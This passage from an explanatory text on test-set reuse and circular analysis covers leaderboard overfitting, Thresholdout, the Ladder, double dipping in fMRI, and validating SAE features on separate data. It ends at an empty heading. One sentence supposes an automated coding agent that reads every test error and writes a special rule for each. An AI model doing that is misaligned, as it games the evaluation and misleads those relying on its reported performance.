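The team can **keep one untouched test set** by setting some patients aside at the start, then scoring the finished model on them once. Of the three options, only this one places no restriction on how people use explanations during development. It also tests the final model, whereas nested cross-validation tests a procedure. In Demircioğlu's experiments, holding out 30% of the development data removed nearly all the bias, although the estimates varied somewhat more between random splits.

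This option requires more data. With equal numbers of patients with and without the condition, an AUC of 0.83 measured on 400 test patients has a standard error of about 0.02. On 60 patients, the standard error is about 0.05, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.83 from 0.75. The hospital team could easily set aside 400 of its 2,000 patients before anyone looked at a plot and use another 400 for the error analysis. A radiomics team with only 100 patients could not, and would do better to settle on a rule and run it in nested cross-validation, even if the rule misses something unexpected that a person studying the plots might have found.

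## Repeated use of one test set

The hospital team scored its classifier twice on the same 400 patients, but teams often reuse a test set many more times. The scores then overstate performance by an amount that depends on how many choices the team bases on them, and even more on whether earlier results influence each choice.

### Picking the best of several models

Suppose a team trains 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 80% on new cases, and scores them all on the same 1,000 test items. Each measured accuracy varies around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model scores about 82.4%. Reporting this figure overstates the model's accuracy by about 2.4 points.

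The inflation grows slowly with the number of models. With 1,000 equally good models instead of 20, it is 4.1 points. For k models and n test items, it is roughly proportional to √(log k / n).

Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the chance errors in any two models' scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it from 2.4 points to 1.2.

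### When each choice depends on earlier scores

That calculation assumes the list of models was fixed before anyone saw a score. In adaptive reuse, the team uses each score to decide what to try next, then scores the result on the same items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of questions when the questions are fixed in advance, but can grow in direct proportion to that number when they are adaptive.

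An attack on competition leaderboards shows how bad this can get. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a participant who has no model at all and only wants a high score on n hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Look at the k scores and discard every list that got fewer than half the labels right.
3. For each item, submit the majority vote of the remaining lists.

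A list that scored above 50% by luck has, on average, a probability of about 0.5 + 0.4/√n of being right about any particular test item. The majority vote adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that its score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n). With 1,000 items and 400 lists, the vote would be right on about 64% of the test items but only 50% of new ones. The best of the 400 lists would score just under 55% on the test set.

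The difference comes from the number of possible final answers. Someone who picks the best of k fixed lists has k possible final answers. In the attack, the participant keeps or discards each list depending on its score, so there are 2^k possible final votes. Replacing k with 2^k in √(log k / n) gives a value proportional to √(k/n).

This is a worst case that takes some effort to reach, because it involves combining hundreds of weak clues about individual labels. A developer who tries sensible changes and keeps the ones that help does not do this.

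### Why explanations could make it worse

The same kind of counting applies to explanations. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) measures what an analyst has learned from held-out data in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the analyst has learned at most b bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^b times what it would be on fresh data.

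An accuracy score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it conveys at most 10 bits. A list of the items that a model with 80% accuracy got wrong can convey about 722 bits. If there are only two classes, that list and the model's predictions together reveal the label of every test item. The attributions may add no information about the labels, but they show what the wrong cases have in common, and therefore which change to the model would fix them.

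One look at the errors would do as much damage as 72 scores only if some of what the errors reveal is due to chance and developers act on most of what they see. The first condition holds for any finite sample, but the second is much more doubtful.

The hospital team had 12,000 attributions available and deleted one input. Choosing among its 31 options (deleting one of the 30 inputs, or none) takes about 5 bits. Whatever else the team noticed had no effect on the model, so it could not have inflated the score. After seeing a score, a team often decides only whether to keep its latest change, which takes one bit. By this measure, looking at the explanations gave the team about as much information to act on as seeing five scores.

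However, a team using only scores would need up to 31 of them to find the deletion that most improves its result, while explanations might point to it immediately. Limiting the number of test-set evaluations therefore gives little protection if developers can also read explanations of test errors. Developers also remember what they read, so one session with the plots may influence ten later changes. At the extreme, an automated coding agent could read every error and write a special rule for each, which would use nearly all of the 722 bits. For a person making a few simple changes, the damage is probably closer to that from seeing several scores than from seeing a hundred.

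### Measurements on 2,047 datasets

Roth used the same method to measure selection and other kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. Each dataset has two classes to predict, and the median number of inputs is 18. Roth ran a clean workflow and a leaky one on each dataset with the same folds and random seed. The leaky workflow contained one deliberate error, and the difference in AUC between the two workflows measures the error's effect. A rule fixed in advance assigned each dataset to a discovery half or a confirmation half, and the main effects were nearly identical in both halves.

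Roth studied the effect of selecting models by test performance, using a pool of 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regression and decision trees. Picking the configuration with the best test AUC out of ten, instead of one at random, gave an average gain of 0.040, and the gain was positive on 92% of the datasets. The average gain was 0.022 with five configurations and 0.044 with all 19. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.045, using the test set to decide when to stop training added 0.008, and preprocessing errors added at most 0.005.

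Roth then repeated some of the experiments on subsamples of different sizes:

| Rows | Best of ten seeds | Best configuration by test score | Preprocessing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.000 |

Roth treats the gain from choosing among seeds as pure noise, which disappears with enough data. The gain from choosing among configurations is partly real, so some of it remains. It was still 0.035 at 100,000 rows, and Roth does not count that remainder as leakage.

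The seed gain convincingly falls as the number of rows grows, but the size of the fall fits pure noise less well. Pure noise should shrink with the square root of the number of rows. That predicts a sixfold fall between 50 and 2,000 rows, but the gain only halved. Between 2,000 and 5,000 rows it should have fallen by about a third, but it fell by almost nine-tenths. Roth used 239 datasets for sizes up to 2,000 rows and 152 others for larger sizes, so the second drop may partly reflect the change of datasets.

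The zero point for choosing among configurations is also off. When the leaky workflow had only one configuration to choose from, the average difference should have been zero, but it was −0.021. That average covers 2,047 datasets, and the difference was positive on only 20% of them, which is too consistent to be noise, as Roth claims it is. The two workflows probably differ in some other way, and if the same offset applies with ten configurations, the gain from choosing is nearer 0.06 than 0.04.

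Roth's second seed experiment, which used up to 100 seeds, gave much more regular results. The gain for random forests was 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. The best-of-k calculation gives exactly these figures if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.0105. Logistic regression showed no gain because it produces the same model with every seed.

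The study covers only tabular data and measures errors that Roth inserted deliberately rather than found in real projects. Roth is the sole author, used language models as the main tools for writing and analysis, and develops software meant to prevent this kind of leakage. The raw result files were not yet public when the paper appeared, and Roth calls for replication on datasets that someone else has chosen.

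### The reusable holdout

If the danger lies in how much developers learn from the held-out data, one remedy is to tell them less. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developers and the held-out set. The developers can do anything they like with the training set. They can ask about the held-out set only through questions whose answers are averages over cases, such as "On what share of cases is this classifier right?" For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

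1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training average. The developers learn only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, return the held-out average with fresh noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

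The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one held-out case would barely change the probability of any answer. Developers who see only these answers cannot fit a model closely to the particular cases in the set. The number of questions they ask can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times they overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of that size.

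Dwork and colleagues tested this on pure noise, with 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows of 10,000 inputs each. A simulated analyst kept inputs whose correlations with the label agreed in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary held-out set, the reported accuracy was over 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, it was off by at most about 4 percentage points. In a second test, 20 of the inputs carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

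These experiments used much looser settings than the proof requires. Suppose a team wants 100 answers that are all within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability, and sets a budget of ten. The theorem then requires a held-out set of about 55 million cases, whereas using a fresh test set for every question would require only about 166,000 cases in total. With that budget, the theorem requires less data than fresh test sets only beyond roughly 30,000 questions. Thresholdout may well work with far less data than the theorem requires, as it did in the experiments, but then the team is relying on the experiments rather than the proof.

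### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler and serves a narrower purpose, which is to keep a leaderboard accurate:

1. The organiser records each participant's best score so far.
2. When a participant submits a new model, the organiser scores it on the hidden labels.
3. If it beats the old best by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
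4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best score again.

Participants therefore learn almost nothing from small changes or failed attempts. With a margin of 0.01, a participant's score can improve only about 100 times, which limits how much they can learn from the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the k submissions. This bound applies only to the best score so far, because the Ladder gives no estimate for models that fail to improve on it.

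In practice, Blum and Hardt set the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new model and the old best. They simulated the random-guessing attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as the error from picking the best of the random lists. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on predicting photo quality. The rankings barely changed, though those participants had overfitted little.

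*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to overfit the Ladder severely when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten colleagues who each track their own best score so far and share what they learn would have the same effect as ten accounts.

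### When the question is "show me the errors"

In the theory of adaptive reuse, any inspection of the data counts as a query, including reading explanations, but neither algorithm can answer that kind of query safely. Replacing one held-out patient with another would completely change that patient's attribution plot, and differential privacy rules out such dependence on a single case. The Ladder's proof fails too, because it assumes that participants see only a short series of scores. Once a developer has read explanations of test errors, neither guarantee holds for that test set, even if every later score goes through one of the algorithms.

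**Explanations of training cases** are safe to read because Thresholdout places no limits on what developers do with the training set. Developers can read all of them and use the held-out set to check the resulting changes. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a similar division, in which scientists form hypotheses on an exploration set and confirm them on separate data.

**Averaged attributions** also work, because Thresholdout can estimate the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. The hospital team could rescale the attributions to that range and ask for the average contribution of the clinic code among misclassified patients, counting correctly classified patients as zero. If the answer is close to the one on the training set, the query uses none of the budget. But the team could no longer notice anything it had not thought to ask about.

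**Yes-or-no answers from a separate reader** would allow for human judgement. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm accepts any yes-or-no question about the held-out data but limits the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. With 100 questions and at most three "yes" answers, there are 166,751 possible sets of answers, which is about 17 bits of information, compared with 100 bits if "yes" answers were unlimited. A colleague outside the team could read the explanations and answer questions such as "Does an input with no medical rationale dominate the errors?" Dwork and colleagues do not discuss human readers, but their proof depends only on the number of possible sets of answers, so it should not matter whether a person or a program gives them. The colleague would have to reveal nothing else and take no part in building the model.

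This approach needs a large test set. By a standard bound, a team with 10,000 test items can learn about 66 bits from them and still have a 95% chance that its final accuracy score is within 0.05 of the true accuracy. With 1,000 items, the team can learn less than two bits.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

For about a decade, researchers routinely compared models on the same public images from two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues largely reject the idea that repeated testing had inflated the original scores, although later papers often cite the ImageNet drops as proof that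 it had, as does Roth.

They argue that if reuse had caused the drops, newer models should have lost more than older ones, because researchers had chosen them after more rounds of testing on the same images. But newer models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the oldest method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test set for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 points for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

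Recht and colleagues suspect that the new images were slightly harder. They had paid workers to judge whether each candidate image showed a given object, and they built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. In one set, each image had been selected by 93% of workers on average, and models scored 2 points higher than on the original set. In another, the average was 73%, and models scored 12 points lower than on the original. The choice of images alone could therefore change accuracy by 14 points.

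This explanation is incomplete, because the original images averaged 71%. By this measure, the set with the 12-point drop was no harder than the original, so the measure must miss some of what makes an image difficult. Recht and colleagues also concede that reuse might have left every model's true accuracy below its score by the same amount, which their test could not detect. A harder test set also tends to hurt weak models more than strong ones, which could hide a small effect of reuse on the newer models. The results are good evidence that reuse did not mislead researchers about which models were better, but weaker evidence that it left the scores accurate.

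Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner test. It normally splits each test set at random into a public part, which provides scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The two parts are then equally hard on average, so a gap between their scores points to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of overfitting, and even among the best submissions the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had splits that were not random or very small test sets, including one with only 209 items in each part.

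That result is about what the best-of-k calculation predicts. With a public test set of 5,000 items and 1,000 submissions that all have a true accuracy of 90%, the highest score would be about 1.4 points too high if the submissions' errors were independent, and about 0.7 points too high if their scores had a correlation of 0.75. The worst case for adaptive reuse would be many times larger. It doesn't occur, Blum and Hardt suggest, because developers who use test scores only to check whether a model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce too narrow a range of models for anyone to exploit chance patterns in the test labels.

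Deliberately tuning a model to raise its score on a test set can still cause overfitting. In a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

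More recent evidence points in the same direction but is more limited. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together during a competition, with a lot of variation and large gaps in some competitions. Roth's larger effects from 2026 do not contradict this, because Roth made a different comparison. Roelofs and colleagues compared the same submission on two sets of data, whereas Roth compared the best-scoring model with one chosen at random, so some of Roth's gain is real. Roth's datasets also have a median of only 1,900 rows. Neither source shows what happens to a language-model benchmark that many developers consult for years.

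It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to explanations. Kaggle participants normally see only scores, not which test cases they got wrong, so the competitions are weak evidence about developers who read test errors. The labels for CIFAR-10's test images and ImageNet's validation images are public, and the rankings held up even though researchers could study individual mistakes. But those sets contain 10,000 and 50,000 images, while the hospital team tested on 400 patients and reported an AUC improvement of 0.02. With that few patients, picking the best of ten equally good versions could inflate the AUC by about 0.03, or by half that if the versions mostly make the same errors.

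## Finding and testing an internal feature on the same data

Selection leakage can also distort an interpretability finding before anyone acts on it. A researcher might search a language model for the SAE feature that best separates honest prompts from deceptive ones, then report how well that feature separates those same prompts. This is *circular analysis*, which means selecting a feature, neuron or layer for an effect and then measuring that effect on the same data. The result is too high for the same reason that the best of ten models' test scores is too high, but here there are often thousands of candidates.

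### The problem in brain imaging

The term "double dipping" comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes linked to blood flow in about 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually select the voxels that respond to something before analysing them more closely. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term for doing both steps on the same data. The second step is valid only if its result would be statistically independent of the selection when there is no real effect. Choosing voxels by their position in the brain meets this condition, but choosing voxels that respond more to faces than to houses and then testing for that difference in the same data does not.

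In one demonstration, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified which judgement people were making with over 90% accuracy, but it did just as well when the team replaced the scans with random numbers. The even runs were not an independent test, because the team had already used them to choose the voxels. When the team selected voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the judgement fell to chance. Accuracy at identifying the object's category, which had also been above 90%, fell to about 75%, so the first analysis had exaggerated a real effect.

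Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the distorted result, and some distortions might be small.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem because some published correlations were implausibly high. Measurement noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate, even if the things they measure are perfectly related. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for a personality questionnaire and 0.7 for a voxel, the limit is √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75. Many studies reported higher correlations, including one of 0.88 from 13 people. Vul and colleagues contacted the researchers behind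 55 such articles, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had chosen voxels for their correlation with the personality measure, then reported that correlation from the same data.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small study, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so any that pass are probably overestimates. This happens even if researchers correct properly for the number of voxels they tested.

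### From voxels to features

In a language model, the equivalent of a voxel is a neuron, an SAE feature, a layer or a circuit (a group of connected components that together produce some behaviour). The labels on the prompts correspond to the experimental conditions, and the model's activations correspond to the scans. A circuit analysis is circular if a researcher keeps the connections that matter most on 200 prompts, then reports how well the resulting circuit reproduces the model's answers to those same prompts.

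Interpretability researchers can often collect new data more cheaply than neuroscientists, because they need new prompts rather than expensive scanner time. The exceptions are when the behaviour is rare or needs expert labelling.

Suppose a researcher has 16,000 SAE features and 200 prompts, half honest and half deceptive, and none of the features is related to honesty. On 200 prompts, the AUC of an unrelated feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. If the features are independent and can separate the classes in either direction, the best one will be about 4.1 standard deviations from 0.5. Its AUC will be about 0.67, and a significance test that ignores the search will give a p-value of about 0.00004. On 200 new prompts, the same feature has an expected AUC of 0.5, and its AUC will usually fall between 0.42 and 0.58.

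That calculation treats every feature as active to some degree on every prompt, but real SAE features are inactive most of the time. If each feature were active on exactly 10 of the 200 prompts, the chance that all ten belonged to the same class would be about 1 in 650, so about 25 of the 16,000 features would be active in only one class. Their AUCs would be only 0.55, because they miss most of the prompts in that class. But a researcher who read the ten prompts that activate one of these features might find that all ten were deceptive, even though only about half of the new prompts that activate it would be.

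The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.000003, which rules out almost all the flukes but does not remove the exaggeration that Yarkoni describes. To pass, a feature needs a measured correlation of about 0.32 with the label on these 200 prompts. A feature with a true correlation of 0.2 would pass less than 4% of the time, and whenever it did, its measured correlation would be at least 60% too high. Measuring the chosen feature again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate.

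A common way of finding features selects them before cross-validation. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes ranking features by the difference in their average activation between two classes of labelled text and keeping the top 16 to 256. The method then fits a classifier to those features, using cross-validation to set how strongly to penalise extra ones. As with pruning before cross-validation, any accuracy reported from this stage would be too high, because the held-out text also helped select the features. This does little harm if the researcher treats the result as a list of candidates, and the paper calls this stage "hypothesis generation".

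### Layers, positions, thresholds and strengths

Researchers who select features carefully may still use the data they report results on to make other choices. A probe for deception could read any of 32 layers at any of five token positions (tokens are the words or pieces of words a model processes), which gives 160 possible probes. If each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score on 200 prompts would be about 87% with independent errors, or about 84% if the probes' scores had a correlation of 0.75.

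| Choice | Data for making the choice | Data for the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Labelled validation prompts, scored at every layer | New labelled prompts, scored only at the chosen layer |
| Token position | Validation prompts with varied wording and length | New prompts, preferably from templates that played no part in the choice |
| Threshold for raising an alarm | Enough harmless prompts to count false alarms; for a 1% rate, at least 1,000 | New harmless and harmful prompts, with the threshold fixed |
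| Steering strength | Prompts that test the target behaviour, plus ordinary prompts that would reveal damage | New prompts of both kinds, at one strength |

Choosing the token position at which to measure a feature is much like choosing the time window in which to analyze a brain recording. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites a study whose researchers openly said they had chosen the time window after inspecting the recorded waves. More often, according to the catalogue, researchers alternate between looking at the data and testing for months until they lose track of which came first. The same thing can happen to anyone who plots a feature's activation across a prompt and then decides to measure it at the peak.

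Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. Too small a multiple has no effect, and too large a multiple makes the text incoherent, so researchers try several. They sometimes check the best one by rerunning the same prompts with a different random seed. This accounts for chance in how the model sampled its answers, but not for chance in which prompts they used.

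Selecting prompts can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who divide neurons into groups by their initial activity and then find that activity increased in the least active group. Noise alone can produce this increase, because some neurons were in that group only by chance. Similarly, suppose a model fails on a certain kind of prompt at random 30% of the time. If a team collects prompts that failed once and runs them again with steering, about 70% will succeed even if the steering does nothing.

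### Explanations that carry the answer

In the cases so far, labels influence which part of the model or which prompts a researcher selects. A feature-attribution method can also let each case's label influence which inputs an explanation shows, so that the choice of inputs reveals the label.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a small example. Two independent inputs can each be 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. For each case, a method shows the user at most one input:

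| First input | Second input | Label | What the method shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First input is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second input is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second input is 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Anyone who learns this pattern can identify the label every time, even though neither input alone determines the sum. The missing information comes from *which* input the method shows. Someone who takes the explanation at face value would wrongly conclude that one input is enough.

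Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the inputs it includes. Changing the label or any hidden input must not change that probability. The example breaks this condition because, when the second input is 1, the method shows it if the hidden first input is 0 but not if the first input is 1.

Their method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing inputs in steps. It bases each step only on the inputs already revealed, and never hides them again. The drawback is that the first step must use the same selection rule for every case, because no inputs have been revealed yet. Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested four earlier methods on a problem with ten inputs, where they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage. All four exceeded that limit, and one of them, TabNet, predicted the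 label perfectly from two inputs, even though the label depends on all ten.

SHAP and many other attribution methods have a related problem. They explain one class at a time, scoring inputs by how much they support it. If a researcher asks for an explanation of the *correct* class, the top-ranked inputs will favour the right answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note that includes "pt denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

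Jethani and colleagues tested seven such methods on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge notes. They explained the correct class, kept only the highest-scoring inputs and measured how well a second model could predict the label from them. On all three datasets, for many of the methods, the second model predicted the label better from some of the inputs than from all of them. Part of this gain could be due to error in the second model, which may handle short inputs better. But the gain was much smaller for methods that never use the label and so provably cannot leak it on average.

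Withholding test labels from the explanation method solves this problem. A fresh test set does not, because explaining each new case would also use its correct label. Without the labels, researchers can explain the class the model predicts. On average, this reveals nothing extra about the true label, but it can make the prediction look more certain than it was by hiding evidence against it.

The same mistake is possible with internal features. A researcher might find the ten SAE features that most support the correct answer to each prompt, then show that those ten are enough for the model to give the correct answer. Because the researcher used the correct answer to choose the features, this result would be weak evidence of how the model finds that answer.

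### Confirming a finding on separate data

A method called HypotheSAEs shows how to keep discovery and confirmation apart. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed it to find out which properties of a text predict some outcome, such as which headlines attract more clicks. It has three steps, followed by a test:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts.
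2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the SAE features, with a penalty strong enough to leave exactly 20 of them.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".
4. Have a language model mark which held-out texts fit each description, and test whether the descriptions predict the outcome there.

The headline dataset had 8,800 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and 4,400 held-out examples. For 20 descriptions, the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The correction only had to cover those 20, rather than every feature in the SAE, because the held-out texts were not used to choose them. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with at most 24 for three competing methods. Chance alone would produce about 0.15 passes in 60 tests.

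The final step tests the verbal description instead of the feature's activation, so a misleading description is likely to fail even if the feature predicts the outcome. A description can pass even if it predicts the outcome only weakly. The 15 that passed for headlines had individual AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. A feature can also replicate because it tracks something else, such as the topic of a debate rather than the speaker's party. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for variables that the researcher names. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs a large set of SAE-based concepts with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once.

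Researchers with too few prompts for a separate test set can use *split-half replication*. They search for features in one half of the prompts and measure them in the other, then swap the halves. They can also check whether both searches find the same features. If nothing real is present, two independent lists of the top 20 features out of 16,000 will share 0.025 on average, so even one or two matches are informative. Finding no matches is harder to interpret, because an SAE may contain several near-duplicates of the same feature and each search uses only half the data. Prompts from one template need to stay in the same half, as records from one patient do in a medical dataset.

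### Random labels and random models

Controls can show how impressive a result would look if there were nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some of its voxels appeared to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes a similar check. The researcher runs the full analysis on B control versions that lack the effect, then computes

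p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real result) / (B + 1).

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

**Random-label controls** extend the label-shuffling check for pruned inputs to the search for features. After each shuffle, the researcher has to repeat the whole search. In the example with 16,000 features, the best feature under shuffled labels would typically have an AUC of about 0.67, and in 5% of shuffles it would exceed 0.69. The feature found with the real labels therefore needs an AUC above 0.69 to count as evidence. If the researcher only retested that feature on shuffled labels, the control AUCs would centre on 0.5, and a fluke would look convincing.

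**Random-model controls** keep the labels but replace the model's trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments, each with 100 random models.

In one experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the layers of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random models. In another experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random models. The last experiment used representations of place names in Pythia-160m, a small model, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The representations before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained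 model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

The probes in these experiments had been cross-validated, so their accuracy on new text was probably real. But it would be a mistake to credit the model's training with information that the words themselves supply. A review containing the word "awful" is probably negative, and much of that information can survive a pass through random layers. A probe that detects negative reviews is useful even if it would have worked as well on a random network, but in that case it is poor evidence that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

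The paper exempts exploratory work from its proposed framework, which seems right as long as researchers test the resulting ideas separately.

### When the evidence comes from an intervention

A correlation on a few hundred prompts can be a fluke. Switching off a feature is a more direct test, because if the model's answer changes, the feature must have affected that answer. Held-out prompts may still be needed to check whether the feature has the same effect elsewhere.

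When a researcher switches off a feature in a model with fixed weights, the probability of each answer to a tested prompt changes by an exact amount, and no coincidence in the labels can produce that change. A researcher who only wants to explain one particular answer needs no other prompts. But most claims, such as "this feature controls deception", cover more than the tested prompts, and the effect of an intervention varies from prompt to prompt.

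Selecting the largest effect then causes the same bias as before. Suppose switching off any one of 16,000 features raises the probability of a deceptive answer on some prompts and lowers it on others. Each feature's effect averages zero over all prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from prompt to prompt. If the effects are independent between features, the feature with the largest average effect on 200 prompts will appear to change the probability by about 3 points. Its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

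Intervening on a feature can test whether it affects a model's output, which held-out correlations cannot show. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected SAE features on 7,063 prompts and tested the effect of intervening on them in 1,755 other prompts. In one example, a model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this rate, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues say they picked this example after seeing the overall results.

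Guo and colleagues tested whether a probe's weights correctly predicted the direction of a feature's effect, in cases where switching off the feature had some effect. The weights were right in only 17–35% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were right in 91–97%. The probe did worse than chance, probably because it reads only the last token and so predicts no change for features that are active only on earlier ones. Features chosen by the gradient method also had larger average effects on held-out prompts than those chosen by correlation or probe weights. A researcher who plans to steer a model would therefore do better to select features by their estimated effects, and then measure those effects on new prompts.

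Models often contain several components that could each produce the same answer, so switching one off may change nothing because another takes over. For the same reason, several incompatible circuits can pass the same tests. Adding prompts does not help to tell these circuits apart, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions.

Recent work has begun to apply formal statistical tests to SAE features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations with each other but have no link of their own to the label. An original feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) instead tests the effects of switching features off. Its method limits the expected share of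 discoveries that are false, even if researchers check the results as they come in and stop at any point.

Khera tried both approaches on GPT-2 small, another early language model, with a task that requires working out which of two named people is receiving something. The intervention test kept six of 89 candidate features, while knockoffs kept none. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. The candidates that failed may still have small effects that the test had too little data to detect. This kind of guarantee assumes that the researcher chose the candidates without using the test prompts. If the researcher picks features because switching them off had large effects on certain prompts, and then tests them on those same prompts, the analysis is circular again.

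## Filtering training data with probes and attribution scores

Developers can also act on an interpretability finding by changing what a model learns from. If a language model has picked up an unwanted habit, they can look for the training examples responsible, take them out and train again:

1. Choose a behaviour and write prompts that bring it out.
2. Score every training example for its contribution to the behaviour, using a probe or another training-data attribution method.
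3. Remove or relabel the top-scoring examples.
4. Retrain the model from the same starting point.
5. Measure the behaviour again.

Filtering training data with probes and attribution scores can work almost perfectly when researchers have deliberately contaminated the data. On real training data, it has worked for refusals of harmful requests but done little for most of the other behaviours researchers have tried.

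### Where leakage enters the loop

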